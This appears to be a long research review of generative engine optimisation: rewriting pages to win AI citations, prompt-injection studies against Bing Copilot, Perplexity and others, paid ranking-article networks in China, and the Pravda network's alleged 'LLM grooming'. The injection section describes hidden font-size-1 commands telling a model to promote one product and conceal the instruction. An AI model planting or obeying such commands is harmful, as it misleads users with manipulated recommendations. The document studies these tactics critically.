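The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41%. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) objects that marketers often present this figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The figure means only that a page already in the model's input took up more of the answer. The original researchers also tested the method on the commercial service Perplexity, where adding quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1. That test used 200 examples and uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

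The model could also add claims when it rewrote a page. One page about Swiss chocolate gained 132% in visibility after the model credited a figure to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". Another, about robots and jobs, gained 66% after the model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement". The researchers measured visibility, and Martinez notes that they did not strictly require added statistics and references to be true.

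Current systems still respond to rewritten pages. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each. Each brand's products had the same specifications and almost the same prices. The researchers kept the original text on one page and used five GEO methods to produce new descriptions and customer reviews for the others. They then gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking.

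A method called CORE, which repeatedly revises the text based on how models rank it, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. An ordinary seller would probably do worse on ChatGPT, because CORE had used ChatGPT's rankings as feedback. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly instead of opening the pages, usually ranked CORE's version last and chose the original most often.

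The order of the links also had a large effect. With all prices equal, CORE won 94% of the time on ChatGPT when its link came first and 74% when it came last. On Gemini, it won 83% of the time when the researchers shuffled the links, but less than 30% in either fixed order. Shuffling puts CORE first or last about a third of the time, so even if it had won every time its link was in the middle, its overall rate would have been only about 75%. Something besides position probably affected the Gemini results, so that test needs to be repeated.

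Methods are also hard to compare because one may rewrite a whole page while another may only append a short text, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice*. A higher score can therefore reflect more freedom to edit instead of a better technique.

### Instructions to the model

Two studies from 2024 inserted commands to the model into web pages, a form of indirect prompt injection. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected real product pages in 50 categories, with eight brands in each. In every category, they tried to promote the product that a model ranked lowest. An attacking language model proposed text to insert, the target model ranked the eight products, and a program kept the best attempts and had the attacking model improve them.

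This raised the chosen product by an average of 5.0 places with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3 70B. The researchers then put the texts written for GPT-4 Turbo on pages on their own server, repeating each text 15 times throughout the page. They gave the addresses to Sonar Large Online, Perplexity's web-connected model, and the products rose by an average of 2.9 places, just over half the distance to the top. The attack worked on a commercial system whose design the researchers didn't know, but they gave the system the pages, so it did not have to choose them itself.

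Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested Microsoft's Bing Copilot with invented cameras. A typical page had a short, ordinary advertisement followed by white text in font size 1 telling the model to mention only this camera and not to reveal the instruction. When Copilot had to choose between invented cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

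The pages for the invented products ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers named the cameras in their question and told Copilot to look for the invented ones on the researchers' website. They acknowledge that real users are unlikely to ask this way, but doing so kept the false products out of other people's results.

They also ran one test without naming a website. Their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, already ranked near the top of searches for the laboratory. They added a footnote to the page claiming that it was the only reliable source about their work. When asked about the laboratory, Perplexity and Copilot repeated the claim and often didn't cite the laboratory's main website, although that was the highest-ranked result. This test is better evidence about real searches, but it depended on a page that already ranked well for a very specific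 name.

An instruction on one page can benefit a different page. In another test, a separate page contained an instruction for Copilot to cite only an invented newspaper, the Nachmittag Post. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page with the instruction, so a reader who checked the sources would not have found it.

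### Being used and being found

All the controlled tests, apart from the GitHub footnote, either put the page in the model's input or told the system where to look. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a fixed set of candidate documents as the standard way to compare GEO methods. This isolates the effect of an edit, but it leaves out the stage at which most web pages fail. Martinez separates the stages as follows:

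chance of a citation = chance that the system searches × chance that it retrieves the page × chance that it then cites the page

The first factor can be well below one. Martinez cites an audit, based on a small set of Swiss questions, in which ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. Suppose it searches 42% of the time, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the times it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 0.84% of answers. A 40% improvement in the last factor, from 20% to 28%, raises this to 1.18%, a gain of about a third of a percentage point.

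An edit that helps a page at the last stage can hurt it at an earlier one. Martinez gives particular weight to SAGEO Arena, a test that ran rewritten pages through retrieval, reranking and generation in a collection of 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text reduced the pages' presence in the top 20 by about 9%, in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and in the final citations by 6%. A company that tested only the last stage could therefore pay for a rewrite that made its page less visible.

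Other results in the survey support the same conclusion. C-SEO Bench, a comparison of rewriting methods across several subjects, found a significant gain in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject. A study of 112 start-ups found that ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name but mentioned them in answer to only 3.3% of general questions about products of that kind. That gap is a reason for caution about the camera experiment, whose question named the cameras.

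Evidence on visits and sales is weaker still. On one website that optimised some of its pages, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it had left alone also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.8, but a check using a date before the pages were changed could not rule out chance.

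Martinez concludes that changing a retrieved page can change the answer, but that no technique in the reviewed studies has a stable effect, across platforms and over time, on whether systems find the page. Germain's experiment is consistent with this, because his page was easy to find when no others covered the subject. The same 20 minutes spent on a page about the best laptop would probably have achieved nothing.

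### Google's new definition of spam

In May 2026, three months after Germain's experiment, Google changed the definition of spam at the top of its spam policies. The old definition was web content "designed to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". The new one is "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", with two examples: trying to make the systems rank content highly and "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

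Google presented this as a clarification. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports Google's statement that its existing policies already covered its AI features and that it may act against sites that break them. Birdeye, a marketing software company, notes that Google added no new categories of spam. But the old definition mentioned only ranking, and a page can influence an AI answer without ranking well. Martinez cites an audit in which 53% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were not in the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were not in the top 100. The new wording makes it harder to argue that a technique aimed only at the AI answer is allowed.

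Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. If the site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may remove more of its pages or bar it from features such as Top Stories. Google's AI answers draw on the same index as its search results, so they should also stop using a page that Google removes from search.

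Some of the techniques in the GEO studies clearly break the rules. The policy forbids text meant for search engines but not for readers, such as white text on a white background, and this covers the hidden instructions on the camera pages. It also forbids stuffing a page with keywords and generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. In separate guidance, Google accepts AI tools for research and organising original content, but warns that using them to produce many pages without adding value may count as spam.

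The hot dog article is harder to classify. It was a single readable page, with no hidden text, on its author's own website. Germain was trying to manipulate AI answers, so it fits the new definition, but to apply it Google would have to know his purpose or that the contest was fictional. PPC Land reports that Lily Ray, the search specialist who had alerted Germain to the problem, asked why Google's fact-checking and consensus systems had not filtered out such a simple trick. One likely reason is that a consensus check needs several sources to compare, and only one existed.

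Enforcement is also difficult when spammers post on sites they don't own. The policy's section on user-generated spam covers forum posts, blog comments, uploaded files and accounts on hosting services that anyone can join. Google acknowledges in that section that site owners often don't know about this material. If Google lowers a site's ranking, it punishes the owner and honest contributors, while the spammer can open an account elsewhere. Google also can't just treat forums as suspect, since people may have good reasons to want advice from them.

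A related rule covers outside material that a site publishes mainly to take advantage of the site's established ranking, such as a page about casinos on a medical site. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site, so the casino page starts with an advantage. Google may impose a manual action on such pages, but for users in the European Economic Area it no longer does so and may only rank the pages separately from the rest of the site.

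None of these penalties applies to an answer from ChatGPT or Claude. Google's definition covers AI responses in Google Search, and a page that Google has removed may still be available to another company's crawler.

### Where optimisation ends

Publishers have good reasons to optimise their pages. Germain says that Google's traffic to other websites has fallen by as much as 70% for some kinds of search since AI Overviews arrived. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that GEO could help small publishers, who struggle to get the links from other sites that raise a page's rank in ordinary search. When they added references to all five sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. A small publisher would get this benefit only if its page already ranked in the top five.

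Marketers who avoid these tactics may also lose business to those who use them. Nestaas and colleagues asked Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four products and varied how many of the product pages contained an injected instruction. A seller did better by adding one whatever the others did, but when all four did so, each got fewer recommendations than when none had. When its input contained several attacks, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off, and individual restraint won't solve it. Ordinary rewriting has a milder version of the problem. In C-SEO Bench, the gains shrank as more pages adopted the same method.

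Google's definition depends partly on what the publisher is trying to do, which is a poor test by itself because every kind of GEO tries to influence AI answers. Martinez proposes four tests that depend mainly on the content:

- The facts and their qualifications remain true.
- The statistics, reviews and references are genuine.
- The page informs readers and contains no hidden commands to a model.
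- The publisher discloses its commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

The laboratory that tested the Kestrel water filter might move its lead result to the top of its page, add the measured percentage and link to the data, all to get assistants to quote it. The page would pass every test, and the buyer would get a better answer. If the manufacturer added an invented percentage to its own page, that page would fail the second test, although a GEO study could record both edits as "added statistics". In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the instructions for adding statistics allowed hypothetical data, and an automated check found unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", in all 80 product descriptions the method produced. All five methods in the experiment also rewrote customers' reviews, and a real seller who did that would also fail the second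 test.

These tests are hard to apply automatically. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" because people search for those words. Ordinary SEO encourages such matching, and it works on language models too. When an injected text closely matched the user's request, the attacker's camera was the only product in 36% of answers, compared with at most 9% otherwise. To detect whether the shop is cheating, a filter would have to check whether its phones are the best and cheapest. Martinez warns that a strict filter could penalise small firms for describing their own products, while a lenient one would favour whoever can publish the most.

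Lists in which a company ranks itself first are a harder case, because they may contain no false statements and may appear openly on the company's own site. Visitors to the site can see who wrote the list and discount it accordingly. But when an assistant repeats the ranking without naming its author, readers of the answer can't tell that the company ranked itself.

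## A paid network of ranking articles in China

In China, companies can pay agencies to publish lists that rank them first. The agencies use accounts that look like news outlets or independent experts. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces one of these operations from the accounts that publish the articles to the AI answers that cite them. The study covers three platforms where users can publish articles: the video site Bilibili, Baidu's Baijiahao, and 360kuai, whose owner also runs an AI search engine.

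### Following the clients' names

The accounts don't reveal that they work together, so the researchers started by paying a commercial GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company. The articles appeared on one Bilibili account and one 360kuai account, the only accounts the researchers knew for certain were publishing for money.

A paid article has to name the client, and ordinary writers rarely post about the same obscure brand on several accounts on the same day. The researchers therefore used client names to find more accounts. Their program collected an account's other articles, had a language model pick out likely client names from the titles, and discarded names that were generic or well known. It then searched the platforms for the remaining names. It accepted an account into the network if the account had published something since the start of 2025 and met at least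 one of these conditions:

- It promoted two or more clients.
- It used the same title as another account promoting the same client, or a very similar one.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

Accepted accounts supplied more names to search for. The search of each platform ended when, on average, fewer than 15% of the accounts returned by the last five searches were new members of the network.

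By then the program had accepted 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and set aside 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classed as paid promotion and called "placements". The network is probably larger. The researchers estimate that they found about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that a search for client names could reach.

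Payment is inferred for all but the two purchased articles. Only 11% of the placements have an identified client's name in the title. Software classified the rest from the title's wording or the account's history. A person who checked 153 Bilibili articles agreed with 89% of the labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.52.

The membership rule's 92% precision overstates how well it separates network accounts from ordinary ones. In a test sample of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 65 and was right about 60 of them. But 65 of the 72 accounts belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted every account would have had a precision of 90%. The rule rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts. It also requires an account to promote only two clients, and several agencies may serve the same clients, so the data don't establish that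 one company runs the whole network.

The timing of the posts is better evidence that the accounts work together. For the typical obscure brand on Bilibili, when one account posted about the brand in a given week, another account did too 61.5% of the time. When the researchers shifted each account's posting dates at random, the figure was 29.4%. The Bilibili account that published one of the purchased articles also has a close match on Baijiahao, an account with a similar name. Of the Baijiahao account's 17 articles, 16 had the same titles as articles on the Bilibili account, and the two copies typically appeared half a minute apart.

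### Titles in the buyer's words

Hardly anyone follows these accounts. The median Bilibili account in the network had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets the researchers found there. About two-thirds of the main Bilibili accounts published a placement as their first article. They mix placements with reposted news and company announcements, so each account's page resembles a trade publication. An advertiser who wanted human readers would have little reason to pay for this, but a search engine or an assistant can find an article even if its author has few followers.

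Almost all the promotion is for ordinary goods and services. Among placements for lesser-known brands, consumer goods account for 36%, health products 17% and financial services 14%. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found that it mostly promoted gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies.

The usual format is either a list that compares products and puts the client at the top, or an article that answers which brand to buy. On the main Bilibili accounts, such articles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while press releases declined. Chinese assistants were adding web search over the same period. Most of the change came from accounts that entered in 2025, which published half of that year's placements. Lists and buying advice made up 79% of their placements. Among accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share of such articles rose only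 from 7% to 10%.

The titles are worded like buyers' queries. One template, a question about which brand of liver-support tablets is best and safest, appears 448 times on 176 accounts. Another, for a top ten of anti-wrinkle skincare, appears 751 times on 215 accounts. In 2026, 63% of the list and buying-advice titles advertised a ranking of a specific number of products, and 50% repeated the product keyword. The year appeared in 51% of them, but in only 10% of the same accounts' non-promotional titles. About one in six named a type of buyer or a condition, such as liver pills for people with fatty liver.

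PoisonedRAG copied a known question into the planted text so that the text would match a search for it. A vendor can't know how any one buyer will word a question, but it can publish many versions of the likely question, and each may match a different search.

### The king of bicycles

Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements that mentioned one client, a bicycle brand whose name the researchers withhold. Of these placements, which had 716 different titles, 896 were rankings. Many described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king. On Bilibili alone, the phrase appears in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts.

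The researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, three times to rank road-bike brands. Two of the answers described the hierarchy and named the client as king. Of the 98 references across the answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. To a reader, that would look like broad agreement among independent sources.

The pages Wenxin cited included one from a network account on Baijiahao and one from PCauto, a car website outside the researchers' crawl. The two pages share a 2,630-character passage. The researchers can't tell which page copied the other or which one supplied Wenxin's claim. Two Google products treated a network article on Bilibili differently. Gemini repeated the hierarchy, while AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

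### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026, the researchers put nine such buying questions to nine assistants, usually three times each. The network's articles also circulate as copies on other websites, which makes it hard to say whether a cited page came from the network. The researchers therefore counted the cited pages at three levels:

- **Strict:** a network account wrote the page.
- **Extended:** the strict pages, plus pages elsewhere with the same or nearly the same title as a network article for that client, or with a network account's name in the byline.
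- **Broad:** the extended pages, plus any page that names the client.

Of 1,580 pages, 4.5% qualified at the strict level, 7.2% at the extended level and 20% at the broad level. The strict count misses copies, and the broad count includes honest reviews.

A separate test covered 14 other clients with long campaigns and recorded how often the answers named the client and a leading brand in the same category. The last two columns of the table show the results. Metaso, an AI search engine, returned too few answers to include in this test.

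| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Named the client | Named the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
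| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| All | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

Wenxin accounts for about 60 of the roughly 70 pages in the strict count, or 18% of the 338 pages it cited. It drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu owns. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had published for the clients in question, but only 4 of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. The choice of platform matters a great deal for a vendor trying to reach Wenxin.

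The results in the ChatGPT and Gemini rows may not hold for the current consumer products. The researchers reached both through programming interfaces, using GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. ByteDance's Doubao, another widely used Chinese assistant, is missing because it blocks access from outside mainland China and the researchers worked from the United States.

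GEO vendors also use the network to advertise themselves. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promotes.

### Why the figures don't measure influence

The assistants named the clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. With only 14 questions, that gap could be due to chance. The figures also don't measure the articles' effect, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without them. A better comparison would be with equally obscure brands that had bought no articles, or with answers from before each campaign. Some clients also have genuine press coverage, which could account for some of the mentions. The test covered only clients with sustained campaigns, who may have kept paying because assistants were already naming them.

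The citations also don't show whether the articles worked. In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of the others. The articles could explain this difference, but so could product popularity, which may attract both more coverage and more recommendations.

The questions probably favoured the network, since the researchers modelled them on the titles of its articles. The study doesn't show how often real buyers ask in those words, and that frequency is the first factor in the formula for expected effect.

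If the articles do influence answers, publishing more of them doesn't seem to help. Among the 14 clients, those with more placements in the past year were named no more often than the rest. Only a strong relationship would be detectable in such a small sample, and all 14 clients published regularly, so the researchers asked three assistants about 40 more clients with a wide range of volumes. The assistants named the client in 11 of 30 answers for the quarter of clients with the fewest placements, 11 of 29 and 5 of 30 for the next two quarters, and 13 of 30 for the quarter with the most.

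The product category mattered much more. In five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers. In four others, including cat food and air conditioners, they did so in at most 17%. Whether a category had a dominant leading brand doesn't explain the difference, and the researchers found no other explanation. The number of articles may have shown no link with mentions because an assistant reads a limited number of pages, so once a few articles about a brand have reached the model, more articles may add little.

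Articles also failed to hide bad news that was already on record. The network had published articles defending a stock-advice firm, but when the researchers asked whether the firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty.

### A wristband with quantum sensors

On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated a similar service on its annual consumer-rights programme, as Chen (2026) describes in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System and entered details of a made-up smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than ten articles with invented customer praise and ratings, then posted two of them to accounts he had prepared.

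Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name. The model described its "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it for older people. This was a data void, like the BBC reporter's hot dog contest. Over three days, the program then published 11 articles: eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. The insider next asked for smart health wristbands in general, which was a harder test because the models had many real products to choose from. Two models recommended the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. Chen doesn't report how many models the insider tried, so the method's success rate is unknown.

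Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026) describes a test that cost 100 yuan, about 14 US dollars. Journalists from the news site The Paper gave a vendor the details of a fictitious cosmetic clinic in one district of Wuxi. Half a day later, a major AI assistant ranked the clinic first among reliable clinics in the district and described it as a local business founded in 2004. Few pages are likely to compete for such a local question, but a person who asks it may be about to book a procedure.

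### Advertising law and the first fines

Chinese regulators can act against these articles without a special law on GEO. *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (Johnson, 2026) lists the Advertising Law, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the consumer-protection law among those that already apply. The Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2024 enforcement guide applies this requirement to online content that promotes a product without an advertising label. By that standard, an unlabelled placement is covert advertising even if every statement in it is accurate. Google's spam rule, by contrast, depends on whether the publisher is trying to manipulate the results.

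It is less certain whether paying to influence an AI answer counts as advertising. Shen Cheng, a lawyer Chen interviewed, says the law is not yet clear on this, and compares the situation to paid search results a decade ago. Wei Zexi, a student with a rare cancer, chose a hospital that ranked high on Baidu, spent nearly 200,000 yuan there and died. His case led to rules that defined paid search results as advertising and required search engines to label them.

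On 30 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. GMT8 Press's English version of the notice lists malicious marketing through GEO as one form of "AI data poisoning". Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the first phase resulted in action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and the removal of over six million posts. These totals also cover unregistered models, missing AI labels and other violations, so they don't show how much GEO content the regulator removed.

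ITHome's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* describes two fines against GEO vendors, each for 50,000 yuan. In a case reported in October 2026, the market regulator in Shenzhen fined a small vendor that had probed AI models to learn what they tend to cite, invented industry scores and posted them on several platforms. In June, the regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district had fined another vendor for made-up figures on its own website, including a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate.

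The Shenzhen regulator relied on the ban on false publicity in unfair-competition law, not on the missing advertising label. That was probably the easier case to prove. The competition-law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026) explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a regulator who finds an invented ranking need not show that any AI system cited it or that any buyer believed it. They consider it harder to prove that a vendor disrupted an AI service, because a service that uses a false source may still be working properly. The Chaoyang regulator made this harder claim, saying that the false figures had interfered with AI search products.

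They also describe a case that existing rules handle poorly. A company could publish many articles that contain no clearly false statements but together give a one-sided picture. Much of the bicycle campaign may fit this description, since it is hard to prove that a brand is not the "king" of bicycles.

The fines may also be too small to deter anyone. A vendor in Jiangsu province told The Paper that it signed 20 to 30 brands a day, and monthly packages in the trade cost around 1,000 yuan. If those figures are right and each brand buys one month, a 50,000 yuan fine equals about two days of the vendor's sales.

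### How the network changed

The trade continued after the broadcast, but Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that vendors had changed their sales language. Firms that used to offer to make a model recommend a product now offered to improve the "accuracy" of models' understanding of a brand, or to manage its sources. An industry representative told the newspaper that, since the broadcast, clients had become clearer that they wanted AI systems to mention them favourably and consistently.

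Tang and colleagues found that the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall, but the articles changed. On Bilibili, titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles that asked or answered a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%, so most of the lost share went to other formats, such as product news.

The broadcast is a plausible cause because its main example was ranked lists, but advertising regulators were also making rankings riskier. DLA Piper's *China Launches Six Month Enforcement Campaign Targeting Advertising Cautionary Statements* (2026) describes a campaign that began two days before the broadcast and covered superlatives and citations that nobody can verify. In June, the national market regulator issued a guide to enforcement against misleading citations in advertisements. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026)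 write in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* that the guide targets made-to-order rankings and companies that invent a narrow category to rank first in it. A vendor worried about these rules would also have reason to replace "top ten" with "which brand is good?"

The bicycle campaign changed later and more abruptly. From March to August 2026, 87 of its 118 placements were still rankings. In the first days of September, only 9 of 80 were. Many of the other 71 were framed as corrections, warning readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading before giving the brand's "real" standing. Most of the accounts that posted them had published rankings for the same client a month earlier.

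Tang and colleagues note that this switch coincided with the internet regulator's second bulletin, on 2 September, which they say named GEO marketing. But the text in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning. It covers fake disaster footage, impersonation, harm to children and similar abuses. The closest item is about accounts that advertise software for running fake accounts automatically. The bulletin is therefore a weak explanation for the bicycle campaign's new titles, and the client may have ordered something different.

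The assistants were still citing the network's pages when the researchers questioned them in October, after the broadcast, both phases of the campaign and the change in titles. There was no earlier test to show whether they cited fewer than before. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms look for coordination between accounts, because the pattern of copied headlines and same-week posting persisted after the titles changed. However, if extra articles do add little, a vendor could publish fewer of them from fewer accounts, which would make it much harder to find by this method.

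## The Pravda network and the dispute over whether it manipulates chatbots

The Pravda network publishes in bulk for political purposes, much as the vendors in China do to sell skincare and bicycles. It copies pro-Russian news onto dozens of websites in many languages. Some researchers think its operators are publishing for chatbots. Others think chatbots cite it only when they can find nothing better.

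### Millions of articles and few readers

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, describes at least 193 connected websites. The oldest date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Ukrainian towns. In June 2023, they launched five sites that had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses and were aimed at France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States.

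The sites produce nothing original, using software to copy material from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites and translate it, sometimes badly. One French article called the former foreign minister Catherine Colonna "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, yet in November 2023 they averaged only about 31,000 visits each. VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web developer in Crimea, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025 (Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*).

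*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Researchers picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each published over 48 hours in early 2025. They then scaled up the average, 213 articles per site, to all the sites and a full year. Many reports wrongly give the estimate as the number of articles the network published in 2024.

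One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in that sample, and without it the same calculation gives about two million articles a year. But the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined, so the true rate at the time was probably above 3.6 million a year. The rate may have fallen since. The German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles on the German site in three years, or roughly 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

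Hardly anyone reads the Pravda sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators were most likely writing for software, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". It also suggested two other motives, and said all three could coexist. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people and reference sites come across the material, or to make claims more believable by having readers see them in several places.

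The evidence for the grooming motive is circumstantial. The sites' low traffic and poor design fit an operation aimed at machines, but they also fit a cheap operation that rewards volume. The American Sunlight Project notes that the operators began building the Pravda sites in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, the sites for Ukrainian towns, which use nearly the same template and the same infrastructure, began appearing in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

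### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can absorb a Pravda article in training or retrieve it when someone asks a question. Reports on the network often confuse the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training in its headline, but the text includes an accusation by NewsGuard, the news-rating company, that the network infiltrated chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also presents NewsGuard's results as an effect of training. But a link to a Pravda page in an answer is evidence only of retrieval. When researchers found ChatGPT citing sanctioned Russian outlets, an OpenAI representative attributed part of the problem to internet search results rather than direct manipulation of the model, according to Odessa Journal.

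The training route is harder to study because few developers publish their training data. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The archive had 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew future models. But each monthly crawl covers about two billion pages, so even if one crawl contained all 40,000, they would make up about 0.002% of it. Developers also filter the archive and remove duplicates before training.

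DFRLab also tested whether propaganda in the archive had reached a model. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the first sentence of an article and let the model continue. The model reproduced the rest of a January 2023 story from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that story at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, which belongs to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although the archive had nearly 10,000 pages from the site.

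An article's presence in the archive is therefore not enough for a model to memorize it. The test also can't show whether any model has learned from the Pravda network, because Llama's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. A model that can reproduce an article when given its first sentence also won't necessarily state the article's claims as fact when a user asks about them.

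DFRLab cites an experiment by Anthropic and others in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Pravda publishes translated news posts rather than attack documents like these, so 250 of its posts might not have a comparable effect.

An assistant that refused to open the Pravda network's own sites could still find their claims on Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, with almost four-fifths of the links on Russian and Ukrainian pages.

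### Six audits

A NewsGuard audit in March 2025, reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), made the network widely known. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Seven of the ten named Pravda articles as sources, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. In June 2024, before the network tripled its web addresses, NewsGuard had already measured a rate of 31.8% for Russian disinformation in general. The two tests may have used different claims, but the results give no sign that the expansion had much effect.

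Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged NewsGuard's result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories (such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia), and three were general (such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine). Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 34 linked to the Pravda network.

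*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), checked answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for any Russian state-attributed sources, including official channels, state media and covert sites. It found such sources in 18% of answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network.

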